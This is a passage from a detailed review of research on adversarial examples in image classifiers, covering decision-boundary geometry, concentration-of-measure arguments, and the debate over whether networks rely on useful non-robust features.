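| WideResNet, ordinary accuracy | 94.6% | 83.1% | 87.3% |

The robust accuracies come from attacks using 20 steps of projected gradient descent. Using 100 steps against the WideResNet lowered accuracy only from 41.4% to 41.1%, and a search that uses no gradients left 44.5% of the images correctly classified, so hidden gradients are unlikely to explain the result. AutoAttack, which came later, might give lower figures.

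This is much better evidence than a correlation, since the group changed the curvature and the robustness then changed too. But the penalty may also have changed the slope of the loss or the features that the network uses, and it lowered the ResNet-18's ordinary accuracy by nearly 14 points. The result is also compatible with nearly flat boundaries. If a score depends on the image only through w · x, the boundary is exactly flat, however sharply the loss rises as the image moves toward it.

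Adversarial training lowers curvature indirectly, and later researchers have tried to guarantee low curvature. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) derives an upper limit on a network's curvature from limits on its individual layers. If every layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, the limit for the whole network is a simple sum, which training can penalise.

### How many directions lead to a nearby boundary?

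A single minimal perturbation shows only that one path to the boundary is short. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) looked for other short paths. For each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images, they found the shortest perturbation they could, then repeatedly searched for the shortest one at right angles to all the previous ones. They also measured the distance to the boundary in 100 random directions within the space that these perturbations span.

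The distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly as Paiton's group added directions. The perturbations became visible only after about the 50th direction with standard training, and at around the 20th with adversarial training. Between the chosen directions, the boundary was usually not much further away, although it occasionally receded sharply. The group concluded that adversarial examples are not isolated points and do not come from narrow spikes in the boundary.

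The result also shows how far these networks are from linear. A linear classifier with ten classes has only nine independent score differences. Once an attacker has used nine perpendicular directions that span those differences, no change at right angles to them can affect the label. A network with 50 such directions must have boundaries that bend.

This evidence is limited because it covers only fifty of the 3,072 directions and because the group left out boundary points with pixel values outside the valid range, which excluded up to 60% of the random directions for the network with standard training. The measurements are more informative about what affects the boundary. The training method affected its distance and curvature much more than the architecture or test accuracy did, and adversarial training again made it flatter.

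### Does high dimension make vulnerability unavoidable?

Gilmer and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Spheres* (2018) that boundaries must pass close to the data in high dimensions, regardless of what a network has learned. Mahloujifar and colleagues made a related argument in 2019. The argument rests on a mathematical fact known as concentration of measure.

Suppose the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions. Each coordinate of a random point is typically about 1/√n in size, so when n is large, most of the sphere's surface lies close to the equator, whichever equator we choose. If a classifier is wrong on 1% of the surface and the errors form a round cap at the north pole, the edge of the cap is only about 2.33/√n from the equator, so every point in the northern hemisphere is at most about that far from an error.

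Of all regions of the sphere with a given area, a round cap has the fewest points within any given distance of it. So if the errors form any other shape with the same area, at least half of the inputs are within the same distance of an error. For n = 150,528 and an error rate of 1%, that distance is 0.6% of the radius. Reducing the error rate to one in a million only doubles it, to 1.2%.

These distances are of the same order as DeepFool's averages for ImageNet, which were 0.19% and 0.27% of the image's length. But the argument depends on the classifier making errors on some fraction of the inputs, since a perfect classifier would have no error region for inputs to be close to. It also depends on the inputs being spread over the sphere, or having some other distribution that concentrates in a similar way.

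Photographs may not meet the second condition. Neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, and software can compress a photograph to between a tenth and a hundredth as many numbers with little visible change. If photographs have far fewer effective dimensions than pixels, the theorem guarantees only that a decision boundary lies within some larger distance. It would also apply to changes that turn one plausible photograph into another, whereas most adversarial perturbations add patterns that no camera would produce.

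Adversarial training is a more direct objection to the explanation based on dimension. It increased the median perturbation found by SuperDeepFool on ImageNet from 0.09 to 0.80 without changing the number of pixels. Dimension may set some limit on robustness, but ordinary networks are evidently well below it.

The theorems still matter because they prove what can happen. Ilyas and colleagues attribute many adversarial examples to predictive features in the data, but in *Discussion and Author Responses* they accept that other researchers have proved that vulnerability can also arise from concentration of measure or from overfitting to a limited sample.

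### Tilted boundaries and dimpled manifolds

Tanay and Griffin argued for another explanation, that a boundary can separate the training images correctly and yet be tilted so that it passes very close to them in directions in which photographs hardly vary. For example, suppose images have two pixel values, with one class at (−1, −0.01) and the other at (1, 0.01). The boundary x₁ = 0 separates the classes and is a distance of 1 from each. The boundary x₁ + 100x₂ = 0 also separates them, but is only about 0.02 from each. An attacker can cross it by changing x₂ slightly, while x₁, which contains nearly all the visible difference between the classes, stays almost the same.

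According to one analysis of linear classifiers, strong regularisation, such as heavy weight decay, keeps the boundary from tilting, while weak regularisation lets it tilt to fit the training data more closely. This agrees with the 2014 results for linear MNIST classifiers, in which stronger weight decay made the classifiers harder to fool but less accurate.

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, extended the idea to curved boundaries. They assume, as is common, that natural images lie on or near a manifold, a smooth surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. In their account, training first pulls the entire boundary close to this surface, then pushes shallow dimples into the boundary so that each training image falls on the correct side. The shortest path across the boundary is then perpendicular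 to the surface, which would explain why perturbations look like noise and not like parts of the target class.

In small synthetic examples with two or three dimensions, the boundary did develop in these two stages. For a CIFAR-10 network, the average distance from the test images to the boundary fell during the first few epochs and then fluctuated, as predicted, although it was already small before training. The group also used an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images, to estimate which directions lie along the manifold. An attack restricted to the other directions needed only slightly longer perturbations than an unrestricted attack. An attack along the manifold needed much longer ones, which changed the image in ways that made sense to a viewer. For instance, to turn a 7 into a 9, the attack added a circle at the top of the 7.

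The perpendicular perturbations are weaker evidence for dimples than they seem. If the manifold has a hundredth as many dimensions as the image, a random vector has only about a tenth of its length along the manifold. An attack restricted to perpendicular directions gives up so few that it should lose little strength, whether or not the boundary has dimples. Shamir's group left transfer between networks as the main open problem, and could only suggest that different networks adapt to the same manifold.

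### Boundaries follow the directions that separate the classes

The dimpled manifold account implies that a network can use the directions away from the manifold more or less freely. But in *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020) found that how a network uses a direction depends heavily on whether that direction helps to separate the classes in the training data.

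The first experiment used artificial data in 100 dimensions. One direction separated the two classes perfectly, and the other 99 contained only noise. A network with ten hidden layers learned the task without errors. A version of DeepFool that searches only in chosen directions then measured the distance to the boundary. The median was 2.5 along the useful direction, 12.4 when the search could use all 99 noise directions, and 102 in a random three-dimensional subspace at right angles to the useful direction.

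Nobody knows the useful directions for photographs in advance, so the group divided images by spatial frequency. Low frequencies are gradual changes across the picture, and high frequencies are fine detail. For networks trained on MNIST and ImageNet, the boundary was close in the low frequencies and far in the high ones. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, it was about equally close at all frequencies.

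Two experiments tested whether this pattern of distances comes from the data or from the design of the networks. In the first, the group swapped the high and low frequencies in every image and trained new networks on them. For MNIST and ImageNet, the pattern swapped too, though not perfectly. In the second, they trained networks on CIFAR-10 images with the high frequencies removed. The boundaries in those frequencies moved far away, even when the group only briefly fine-tuned a network already trained on the original images. The networks trained on filtered images still classified about 90% of the original test images correctly, while a network trained on the original images classified only 27.45% of the filtered ones correctly.

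These experiments are strong because the group changed the data while keeping the architecture and training method the same. They also count against the dimpled manifold account, which predicts nearby boundaries in directions that lead away from the manifold. High-frequency directions should mostly do so, because image compression discards mainly high frequencies. On ImageNet and MNIST, however, the boundaries were farther away in those directions than in others.

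The group's claim that networks create boundaries only along useful directions is a little too strong. In the artificial data, the distance to the boundary in the 99 noise directions was about five times the distance in the useful one, rather than infinite. The group pointed out that even a linear classifier trained on a finite sample would give those directions some weight.

The work also helps explain why the small perturbations used in adversarial training can change a network so much. On CIFAR-10, these perturbations were almost entirely low-frequency, yet the boundary moved furthest in the high frequencies. In another artificial dataset, the network could separate the classes either with a straight boundary across a narrow gap or with a complicated striped pattern in a different direction. When the gap was small, the network learned the stripes and barely used the gap. Once the gap passed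 a certain width, it switched abruptly to the straight boundary. Slightly moving the training points can therefore make a network replace one set of features with another.

The experiments do not explain why the boundaries are so close to ordinary images. In the first artificial dataset, the boundary was close because the classes were close in the useful direction. Photographs of different classes are usually separated by an l2 distance much larger than 0.09. If boundaries follow useful directions for photographs too, the classes must differ only very slightly in some of those directions.

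## Can a classifier learn the real classes from perturbations alone?

Photographs of two classes may differ reliably even if the difference is very small. If networks rely on such differences, an adversarial perturbation towards "cat" should contain features of real cat photographs, and another network should be able to learn them. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, tested this by training networks on perturbed images labelled with the perturbation's target class instead of the class pictured.

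### Useful, robust and non-robust features

The group's definitions are for two classes, with the label y equal to −1 or +1. A feature is any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data. A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ above zero, if

E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ,

where E is the average over images and their labels. If the classes are equally common, the left-hand side is the correlation between the feature and the label.

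A useful feature is γ-robustly useful, for some γ above zero, if it stays correlated with the label after the worst allowed perturbation of each image:

E[ min over δ in Δ(x) of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ.

Δ(x) is the set of allowed perturbations of an image x, such as all those with an l2 length of at most 0.5. A useful feature is non-robust if an attacker, choosing the worst perturbation in Δ(x) for each image, can make the feature's average correlation with the correct label negative.

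For example, suppose two features each depend on a single pixel value, and the attacker can change either value by 0.1. The first value has a standard deviation of 0.5 and a correlation of 0.6 with the label. After scaling, the attacker can shift this feature by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, so its worst-case average is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, and the feature is robust. The second value has a standard deviation of 0.05 and a correlation of 0.8. The attacker can shift this feature by 0.1/0.05 = 2, so its worst-case average is 0.8 − 2 = −1.2, and the feature is non-robust even though it predicts the label better than the first.

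In this framework, a classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and predicts the sign of the total. The final step of a neural network is similar, so Ilyas and colleagues treat the activations in the layer before the output as the network's features. Standard training rewards a feature only for predicting the label, so it doesn't favour features people notice, such as a tail or a pair of ears, over other signals that predict equally well. The group therefore argues that networks are vulnerable because they are sensitive to features that really do predict the class.

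Ilyas and colleagues do not claim that non-robust features are the only cause of adversarial examples. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) constructed adversarial perturbations from which another network learns nothing useful, and Ilyas and colleagues accept that such perturbations exist.

### Training images rebuilt from a robust network

The group's first experiment tried to remove non-robust features from the training data. Nobody can list all the features in a photograph, so the group used an adversarially trained network as a filter. This was a ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network, trained against l2 perturbations of up to 0.5. For each CIFAR-10 training image x with label y, they did the following:

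1. Compute g(x), the robust network's activations in the layer before the output.
2. Choose another training image at random, whatever its class, as a starting point.
3. Change the starting image by 1,000 steps of gradient descent to make ‖g(xᵣ) − g(x)‖₂ as small as possible, where xᵣ is the changed image. Keep all pixel values between 0 and 1.
4. Add xᵣ to a new training set with the label y.

The result is a robustified image. Suppose x is a picture of a frog and the starting image is a picture of a truck. The robust network represents the robustified image much as it represents the frog picture. Any feature the robust network does not use should keep its value from the truck picture, and because the starting images are random, those values do not predict the labels.

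The group then trained a new network on the robustified images using standard training and tested it on the original CIFAR-10 test set. As a control, they rebuilt the images using a network with standard training instead of the robust one.

| Training | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy, l2 0.25 | Robust accuracy, l2 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Standard, robustified images | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
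| Standard, control images | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |

Starting from random noise instead of photographs gave similar robust accuracy, 48.27% and 29.40%. Stronger attacks, with up to 2,500 steps of projected gradient descent, did not reduce robust accuracy at l2 0.25 below about 48%, so a weak attack is unlikely to explain the result. New networks with other architectures showed the same pattern, so the images probably don't just encode the first network's weights.

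The same training method produced a network with almost no robustness when it used the original images and a fairly robust one when it used the robustified images. Vulnerability therefore can't follow automatically from the architecture or the training algorithm. *Discussion and Author Responses* is more cautious, saying that the data play a role, but not necessarily an exclusive one.

We can be less certain that the procedure removed the non-robust features. It assumes that optimising the robust network's features leaves all other features unchanged. But every feature is a function of the same pixels, and each step of gradient descent changes those pixels. If a non-robust feature of frogs tends to increase along with the robust ones, the rebuilt image may acquire it too.

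Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, found evidence that this happens. When they repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10, the network trained on robustified images correctly classified 42.2% of the test images under l-infinity perturbations of up to 3/255, but only 2.0% at 8/255. An adversarially trained network scored 83.2% and 61.6%. To find out what the less robust network had learned, they rebuilt the images with it instead of the robust network. The new images mostly looked like their random starting images, as they do when rebuilt with a non-robust network. Images rebuilt with the robust network had looked like their labeled class.

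Crawford's group concluded that robustified images still contain non-robust features, possibly because robust features are partly made of them. This weakens the claim that the experiment separated the two kinds of feature, but it doesn't overturn the finding that changing only the training images can make a network much more robust to small perturbations.

### A dog labelled "cat"

The other experiment leaves the visible content of each picture in place and makes it useless for predicting the label. With a photograph of a dog, the procedure is:

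1. Give a network standard training on the original, correctly labelled images.
2. Choose a target class for the dog, here "cat".
3. Run 100 steps of projected gradient descent to lower the network's loss for "cat", and keep the perturbation within an l2 length of 0.5 on CIFAR-10. The picture still looks like a dog, but the network now classifies it as a cat.
4. Put the perturbed picture in a new training set with the label "cat", and leave out the original.
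5. Do the same with every other training image.
6. Give a new network, with fresh random weights, standard training on this set.
7. Test the new network on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

To a person, the new training set looks mislabelled. If the perturbations used only quirks of the first network, the new network could learn those quirks, but they would not help it recognise real cats. Accuracy well above chance on real images would mean the perturbations contain patterns that also occur in real members of the target class.

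The group chose the targets in two ways. In the random-target set, every class is equally likely to be the target, whatever the picture shows. In the fixed-target set, the target is always the next class in the list, t = (y + 1) mod C, where C is the number of classes. They ran both versions on CIFAR-10 and on Restricted ImageNet, which sorts photographs from 203 ImageNet classes into nine groups of animals. "Dog" comes just before "cat" in the Restricted ImageNet list, so every dog in its fixed-target set has the label "cat". The l2 limit for the Restricted ImageNet images, which are larger, was 3.

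| Training set | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | Restricted ImageNet test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random-target set | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Fixed-target set | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10 and 11% on Restricted ImageNet. A network that always answered "dog" could score about 58% on Restricted ImageNet, because 118 of the 203 classes are breeds or types of dog, but neither new training set would teach a network to do this. The random-target labels are spread evenly, and the most common label in the fixed-target set is "cat", which would be right for only about 2% of the test images.

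The results also held on CIFAR-10.1, a separately collected set of test photographs, with accuracies of 55% for the random-target set and 44% for the fixed-target set. The scores are therefore unlikely to be a product of years of tuning on the usual test images.

### Leakage of robust features

A perturbation towards "cat" might also add faint catlike features to the dog image that people would recognise if they were stronger. The new network could then learn from these faint robust features. Goh (2019) raised this possibility in *Robust Feature Leakage*, part of a discussion of the paper that the online machine learning journal Distill organised.

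The reply by Ilyas and colleagues gives an example of how leakage could work. Suppose a feature equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and a perturbation can shift it by at most 0.1. The feature is very robust because no allowed perturbation comes close to changing its sign. In the random-target set, half the pictures labelled "cat" show cats, and the perturbation raises their value to 1.1. The other half show dogs, whose value rises to −0.9. The average for the label "cat" is therefore 0.1, and by the same reasoning the average for "dog" is −0.1. The correlation is weak but has the correct sign, so a network that learns it will classify ordinary cats and dogs correctly.

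With fixed targets, all the pictures labelled "cat" show dogs, and the feature's value in each is −0.9. A network that learns from this feature will associate "cat" with −0.9 and misclassify every ordinary cat and dog. Robust features can therefore only lower test accuracy, so the fixed-target result is the better evidence for non-robust features, even though its accuracy is lower.

Goh measured the leakage by training a linear classifier on only ten features, one per class, taken from a robust linear classifier for CIFAR-10. These features were provably robust to l2 perturbations of 0.25. The new classifier got 23.5% of the ordinary test images right when trained on the random-target set, and 6.81%, which is below chance, when trained on the fixed-target set. Goh compares the 23.5% with a total accuracy of 88%, but that total matches the Restricted ImageNet result, and the CIFAR-10 total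 in the paper is 63.3%. Robust features could therefore account for more than a third of the random-target accuracy. The share might be larger, because a deep network could use robust features that a linear classifier misses.

One of the paper's own controls is consistent with this explanation. When the perturbations came from an adversarially trained network, training on the random-target set still gave 25.2% accuracy, but training on the fixed-target set gave only 5.8%. A robust network's features hardly change under such small perturbations, so the new network had little to learn except leakage.

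The group also tested the CIFAR-10 networks trained on fixed targets against shifted labels, where each picture's label is the class after its true one in the list. Accuracy on these labels measures how much a network has learned from the visible content of its training images. When the perturbations came from a standard network, the new network scored 43.7% on the true labels and 16.2% on the shifted ones. When they came from a robust network, it scored 5.8% and 65.5%. The visible object was an excellent guide to the label in both training sets, but the new network relied mostly on the perturbations when they came from a standard network.

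### A feature that is non-robust only by definition

Goh's other objection concerned the definitions. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, considered features that are weighted sums of pixel values, f(x) = a · x, scaled to a variance of 1. If the attacker has an l2 limit of ε, the average after the worst perturbation has a simple form:

E[ y · f(x) ] − ε ‖a‖₂.

A feature is non-robust if the second term is larger than the first. Goh looked for such features for telling CIFAR-10 trucks from frogs, using the directions along which the images vary. No single direction was both clearly useful and non-robust. The fine-grained directions were less robust than the coarse ones, but also less useful.

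He then built useful, non-robust features in two ways. One was to add up many fragile features that each predict the label only slightly. If these features are not too strongly correlated, their sum can predict the label well. This is close to what Ilyas and colleagues had in mind, and it is similar to Goodfellow's point that tiny changes to many pixels add up.

The other way was to mix a useful, robust feature with a non-robust one that predicts nothing. Suppose the two are uncorrelated, the useful one has a correlation of 0.6 with the label, and an attacker can shift the useless one by 10. Their sum, rescaled to a variance of 1, has a correlation of about 0.42 with the label, and the attacker can shift it by about 7. The sum meets the definition of a useful, non-robust feature, although only its robust part predicts the label. If the networks used only mixtures of this kind, adversarial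 perturbations would contain no information about the classes.

Ilyas and colleagues agreed that their definition allows such mixtures, but replied that the fixed-target experiment rules them out as an explanation. If the features were mixtures, a perturbation from dog to "cat" would change only the useless part. The useful part would still indicate a dog, so the new network would learn to associate it with "cat" and would perform poorly on ordinary images. Goh had already noted, with some surprise, that the experiment distinguishes his two constructions, although the definition does not, and he called finding a better definition an open problem.

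### Learning from a network's mistakes

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, argued that the perturbations are not needed. He trained a smaller network, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10 for only two epochs, after which it classified 63.1% of the test images correctly. He had it label all 50,000 training images and kept only the 18,768 it got wrong, unperturbed and with its wrong labels. A new network trained on these images classified 49.7% of the test images correctly.

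The pictures can even come from a different task. Wallace used a network trained on handwritten digits to label photographs of clothing, so a dress might be labelled "8". A new network trained only on these labelled photographs recognised 91.04% of real digits. The figure rose to 94.5% when he adjusted the brightness and contrast of the clothing photographs to match the digits.

Wallace views these as all cases of distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another from its outputs. The wrong labels come from the first network, so they contain information about it. He illustrated this with 32 random points in a square, each with a random label. A small network learned all 32 labels. A second network, trained only on adversarial examples for the first, gave 23 of the original points their original labels. There was no real pattern to learn, so the second network must have copied part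 of the first's decision boundary.

Ilyas and colleagues replied that the new network can't be copying weights, because their result holds even when its architecture is different. It might be copying features, which is what they had proposed, and copied features help on new images only if they predict the class there. Ilyas and colleagues gave a similar explanation for the mistaken labels Wallace used. A half-trained network might label a horse on grass "frog" because frogs often appear against green backgrounds. A new network trained on that label could learn that green suggests a frog, which is often true.

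This reply seems right for the main question. Wallace's experiment with 32 points shows that a network can learn another's boundary even when that boundary was fitted to random labels, but he tested on the same points that the first network had memorised. On new points with random labels, neither network could have done better than chance. The CIFAR-10 test images, by contrast, were new to both networks and correctly labelled.

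Wallace's experiments do show that learning from apparently mislabelled images is not, by itself, evidence of non-robust features. His networks could use a visible feature, the green background, because the labels were the first network's predictions on the unperturbed images. In the fixed-target set, a rule determines the label and the visible content points to the wrong class, so anything the new network learned about real cats had to come from perturbations with an l2 length of at most 0.5.

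### Repetitions, and a proof for simple networks

The result is easy to reproduce. Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, report that Goh and Nakkiran, both initially sceptical, each reimplemented the experiment and obtained the effect. Nakkiran found that it persisted across many different settings. In 2026, Crawford and colleagues measured accuracies on CIFAR-10 of 62.0% for random targets and 33.4% for fixed targets.

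In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) extended the random-target experiment to five medical image datasets, using l-infinity perturbations of up to 4/255. On PathMNIST, a set of tissue images, the new network's accuracy averaged over the classes was 59.24%, compared with 11% for guessing and 88.55% for training on the original set. On PneumoniaMNIST, it reached 81.62%, compared with 50% for guessing. The group did not use fixed targets or measure leakage, so some of this accuracy may come from robust features.

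The experiments do not explain how a perturbation made for a single image comes to contain information about a whole class. Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations*, proved why this happens in a simple kind of network. It has one very wide hidden layer and two classes, and its weights hardly move during training. In the simplest case, the perturbation for image xₙ is parallel to

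Σₖ yₖ Φ(xₙ, xₖ) xₖ,

apart from a small remainder. The sum runs over all the training images xₖ. With ReLU units, Φ is the chance that a randomly initialised hidden unit is active for both xₙ and xₖ, so it is always positive. Images of one class enter the sum with a plus sign and images of the other with a minus sign. A perturbation that looks like noise is thus a weighted difference between the two classes' training images.

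Kumano and colleagues also considered training a second network on the perturbations alone. They proved that it gives the same answers as the first network for inputs that meet three conditions, which roughly require them to be far enough from both networks' decision boundaries. They proved a similar result for perturbations added to mislabelled images. An earlier proof, in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, covered perturbations of only a few pixels, but required the training images to be at right angles to one another.

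These theorems partly explain the experiments, but the networks used for photographs have many layers, and their weights change a good deal during training. The theorems also don't distinguish robust from non-robust features. A difference between the classes' images includes the visible differences, scaled down until they are invisible, which is the kind of leakage that concerned Goh.

### Why the same perturbation fools different networks

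Predictive features could also explain why perturbations transfer between networks. Networks trained on different samples of the same kind of data should learn many of the same useful features, because the features are properties of the data. A perturbation that reverses one of these features will then affect every network that relies on it. This would explain why, in 2014, perturbations made for a network trained on half of the MNIST digits also fooled a network trained on the other half. It would also explain why networks often agree on the wrong label, which Goodfellow's linear account had explained only partly.

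Ilyas and colleagues tested a prediction of this account. They trained five architectures on the fixed-target set that they had made with a ResNet-50. An architecture that learns well from this set must be good at picking up the features that the ResNet-50 uses. If shared features cause transfer, ordinary networks of the same architecture should also be easier to fool with adversarial examples made for the ResNet-50. The group found that the perturbations transferred more often to the architectures with higher test accuracy after fixed-target training. The same pattern appeared when they counted a transfer only if the second network gave the intended wrong label.

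The result is a correlation across only five architectures. An architecture that resembles the ResNet-50 might learn more from its perturbations and also share its quirks. But shared quirks would not help a network classify ordinary test images, and the group measured accuracy on those images. Nakkiran's perturbations fit the low end of the same trend, since they do not transfer and other networks learn almost nothing from them.

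### When the data and the attacker measure distance differently

The group also studied a case simple enough to solve exactly. The inputs come from two Gaussian distributions, bell-shaped clouds of points with the same shape, centred at μ and −μ. The covariance matrix Σ describes how far the points spread in each direction. A classifier that knows μ and Σ does best if it judges distance relative to this spread, using the Mahalanobis distance, which for a change v is

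√(vᵀ Σ⁻¹ v).

If the directions of spread line up with the pixel values, this means dividing the change in each value by that value's standard deviation and then taking the ordinary length. A change of 0.1 counts as a tenth of a unit if the standard deviation is 1, and as two units if it is 0.05. Both changes count equally toward the attacker's l2 limit. Ilyas and colleagues proved that this mismatch determines how vulnerable the classifier is. For a given total variance, an attacker can do the least damage when the data spread equally in all directions.

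Suppose the class centres are (1, 0.1) and (−1, −0.1), and x₁ and x₂ have standard deviations of 1 and 0.05. A classifier using only x₁ would be right 84% of the time. The best classifier uses both values and is right almost 99% of the time. It predicts the class from the sign of the score x₁ + 40x₂, which is 5 at the first centre. Lowering x₂ by 0.125 there brings the score to zero, although the centres are about 2 apart. The boundary is steeply tilted, as in Tanay and Griffin's account, but here the tilt is not a result of overfitting, because x₂ does predict the class and using it makes the classifier more accurate on new data.

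In this model, adversarial training learns the same centres but overestimates how widely the data spread, by the largest factor in the narrowest directions. With one setting of the attack's strength (λ = 10 in the group's formula), the classifier gives the two values nearly equal weights, and the distance from each centre to the boundary grows from 0.125 to 0.77. The classifier loses some accuracy because it uses x₂ much less.

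## Are non-robust features parts of the patterns people recognise?

The fixed-target experiment showed that perturbations contain features of real classes, but it didn't show what those features respond to in a photograph. In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) proposed that many of these features respond to small pieces of things people recognise, such as the texture of a dog's nose. On this view, a perturbation looks like noise because it changes the small piece without changing the rest of the dog.

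### Three types of feature

Springer and colleagues separate a feature from a pattern, which is a set of images, such as all images that contain a stop sign. They then sort features by the patterns that set them off:

- **Type A** features are robust. They respond to large patterns that people recognise, such as the shape of a whole dog.
- **Type B** features are non-robust and respond to small, highly predictive parts of those same patterns, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. The part may look meaningless by itself, and a small perturbation can alter it.
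- **Type C** features are non-robust and respond to artefacts, which predict the class in a particular dataset but have no connection with the robust features. If one camera had taken most of the cat pictures and left a faint grid in them, a feature that detected the grid would be type C.

A type B feature is entangled with the type A feature whose pattern it shares. Springer's group notes that a real feature could respond to a mixture of parts and artefacts. The distinction between parts and artefacts matters for defences because a better dataset could remove an artefact such as the camera's grid, but not a part such as a dog's nose.

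The group also suggests why a network might learn only the nose. Networks tend to learn simple functions before complicated ones, and once some features predict the labels well, the training loss is low and little gradient remains for learning others. If the non-robust parts are easier to learn, they could keep the network from ever learning the whole pattern. This is speculation, and the paper does not test it.

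### The test

The argument for type B features has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A network trained on the random-target or fixed-target set gets no help from robust features, so whatever it knows about the real classes comes from non-robust ones.
2. In a robustified test image, only robust features predict the label.
3. If the network from step 1 still scores above chance on the images from step 2, its non-robust features must respond to something that comes and goes with the robust ones, and so they are type B.

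Springer and colleagues made their training sets with l2 perturbations of up to 0.5. They robustified the test images with several robust networks, each trained to resist l2 perturbations up to a different size ε. They used CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-9, which has the same nine groups of animals as Restricted ImageNet but with the pictures shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels.

| Test images | Random-target, CIFAR-10 | Fixed-target, CIFAR-10 | Random-target, ImageNet-9 | Fixed-target, ImageNet-9 |
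|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 46.8% | 21.9% | 49.2% | 38.3% |
| Robustified, ε = 1/16 | 23.3% | 11.1% | 24.3% | 23.2% |
| Robustified, ε = 1/4 | 22.1% | 12.8% | 24.6% | 21.8% |
| Robustified, ε = 1/2 | 23.4% | 14.3% | 28.6% | 24.4% |
| Robustified, ε = 1 | 21.4% | 13.2% | 31.4% | 23.7% |
| Rebuilt with a non-robust network | 38.8% | 31.8% | 24.8% | 25.4% |

Random guessing is right 10% of the time on CIFAR-10 and, according to the paper, about 11.1% of the time on ImageNet-9. On robustified CIFAR-10 images, the random-target network scored 21% to 23% and the fixed-target network scored 11% to 14%. On ImageNet-9, the fixed-target network scored about 22% to 24%. Including test sets made with less robust networks widens the fixed-target ranges to 11.0–16.6% on CIFAR-10 and 18.4–24.4% on ImageNet-9.

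The last row of the table is not evidence for type B. A non-robust network supplied the representations for those images, so gradient descent put non-robust features into them directly. A network that has learned only non-robust features can recognise such images whether or not those features are related to what people see. On CIFAR-10, the fixed-target network did better on these images than on real photographs, probably because the visible content of a real photograph pushes it towards the wrong class.

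As in 2019, the fixed-target scores are the better evidence because leaked robust features can only lower them. Without type B features, the fixed-target network should therefore score below 10% on robustified CIFAR-10 images. Springer's group treats the network's actual score as a lower bound on how much type B features contribute.

### Do robustified images contain only robust features?

The second premise is the weakest part of the argument. A feature is robust only to perturbations up to a certain size. A network trained to resist perturbations of 1/16 can rely on features that a perturbation of 0.5 would reverse, and 0.5 is the size that Springer's group used to make the training sets. Images rebuilt with such a network may therefore contain features that are non-robust at 0.5, and the fixed-target network could recognise those features directly.

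The group's results suggest that this happens. On the CIFAR-10 images rebuilt at ε = 1/16, an ordinary network scored 79.9%, but a robust network trained at ε = 0.5 scored only 18.2%. If those images differed from one another mainly in features that survive a perturbation of 0.5, the robust network should have done well. The test sets made at ε = 1/2 and ε = 1 avoid this mismatch. The paper's text describes the fixed-target network as no better than chance when ε is large, but the table gives 14.3% and 13.2% for these two sets. These scores are among the network's better ones, and they are the most relevant.

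Even these sets contain non-robust features. Crawford's group later found that a network trained on robustified images learned features that fairly small perturbations could break. One possible explanation is that raising the robust features of a dog also raises the nose texture because both belong to the same pattern, which Springer's group calls entanglement. Another is that the robust network itself uses some non-robust features, since adversarial training never fully succeeds. Gradient descent would then copy those features into the rebuilt images too, and some of them could be artefacts of type C. Both explanations are consistent with above-chance accuracy.

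### How far above chance are the scores?

On CIFAR-10, the fixed-target network beats guessing by one to four percentage points. The test set has 10,000 images, so 11.1% is about 110 more correct answers than guessing would give, and 14.3% is about 430 more. The random choice of test images would typically move the score by only 0.3 points, so the margins are probably real for this particular network. But the paper gives only one accuracy for each test set, and scores could vary by more than 0.3 points between training runs.

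The apparently much bigger margin on ImageNet-9 depends on a guessing rate of 11.1%, which assumes that the nine groups are equally common or that the network gives each answer equally often. Dogs make up 118 of the 203 original classes, and the training set's size of about 200,000 images implies that the dog group kept most of them. If the test set has the same proportions, a network would score about 23% by answering "dog" for a third of the images, regardless of their label, and spreading its other answers evenly.

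Another of the group's results supports the same conclusion. When a non-robust network supplies the representation, the rebuilt image still looks like its random starting picture, and a robust network should detect little else in it. On CIFAR-10, the robust network scored 9.9% on such images, as we would expect from guessing. On ImageNet-9 it scored about 42%. Two pictures drawn at random from a set with these proportions belong to the same group 37% of the time, so most of that score could come from pairs in which the starting picture and the original were both dogs. The fixed-target network's score on ImageNet-9 also hardly depended on which network had rebuilt the images. Without accuracies averaged over the nine groups, the ImageNet-9 results only weakly support type B, and most of the evidence for it has to come from CIFAR-10.

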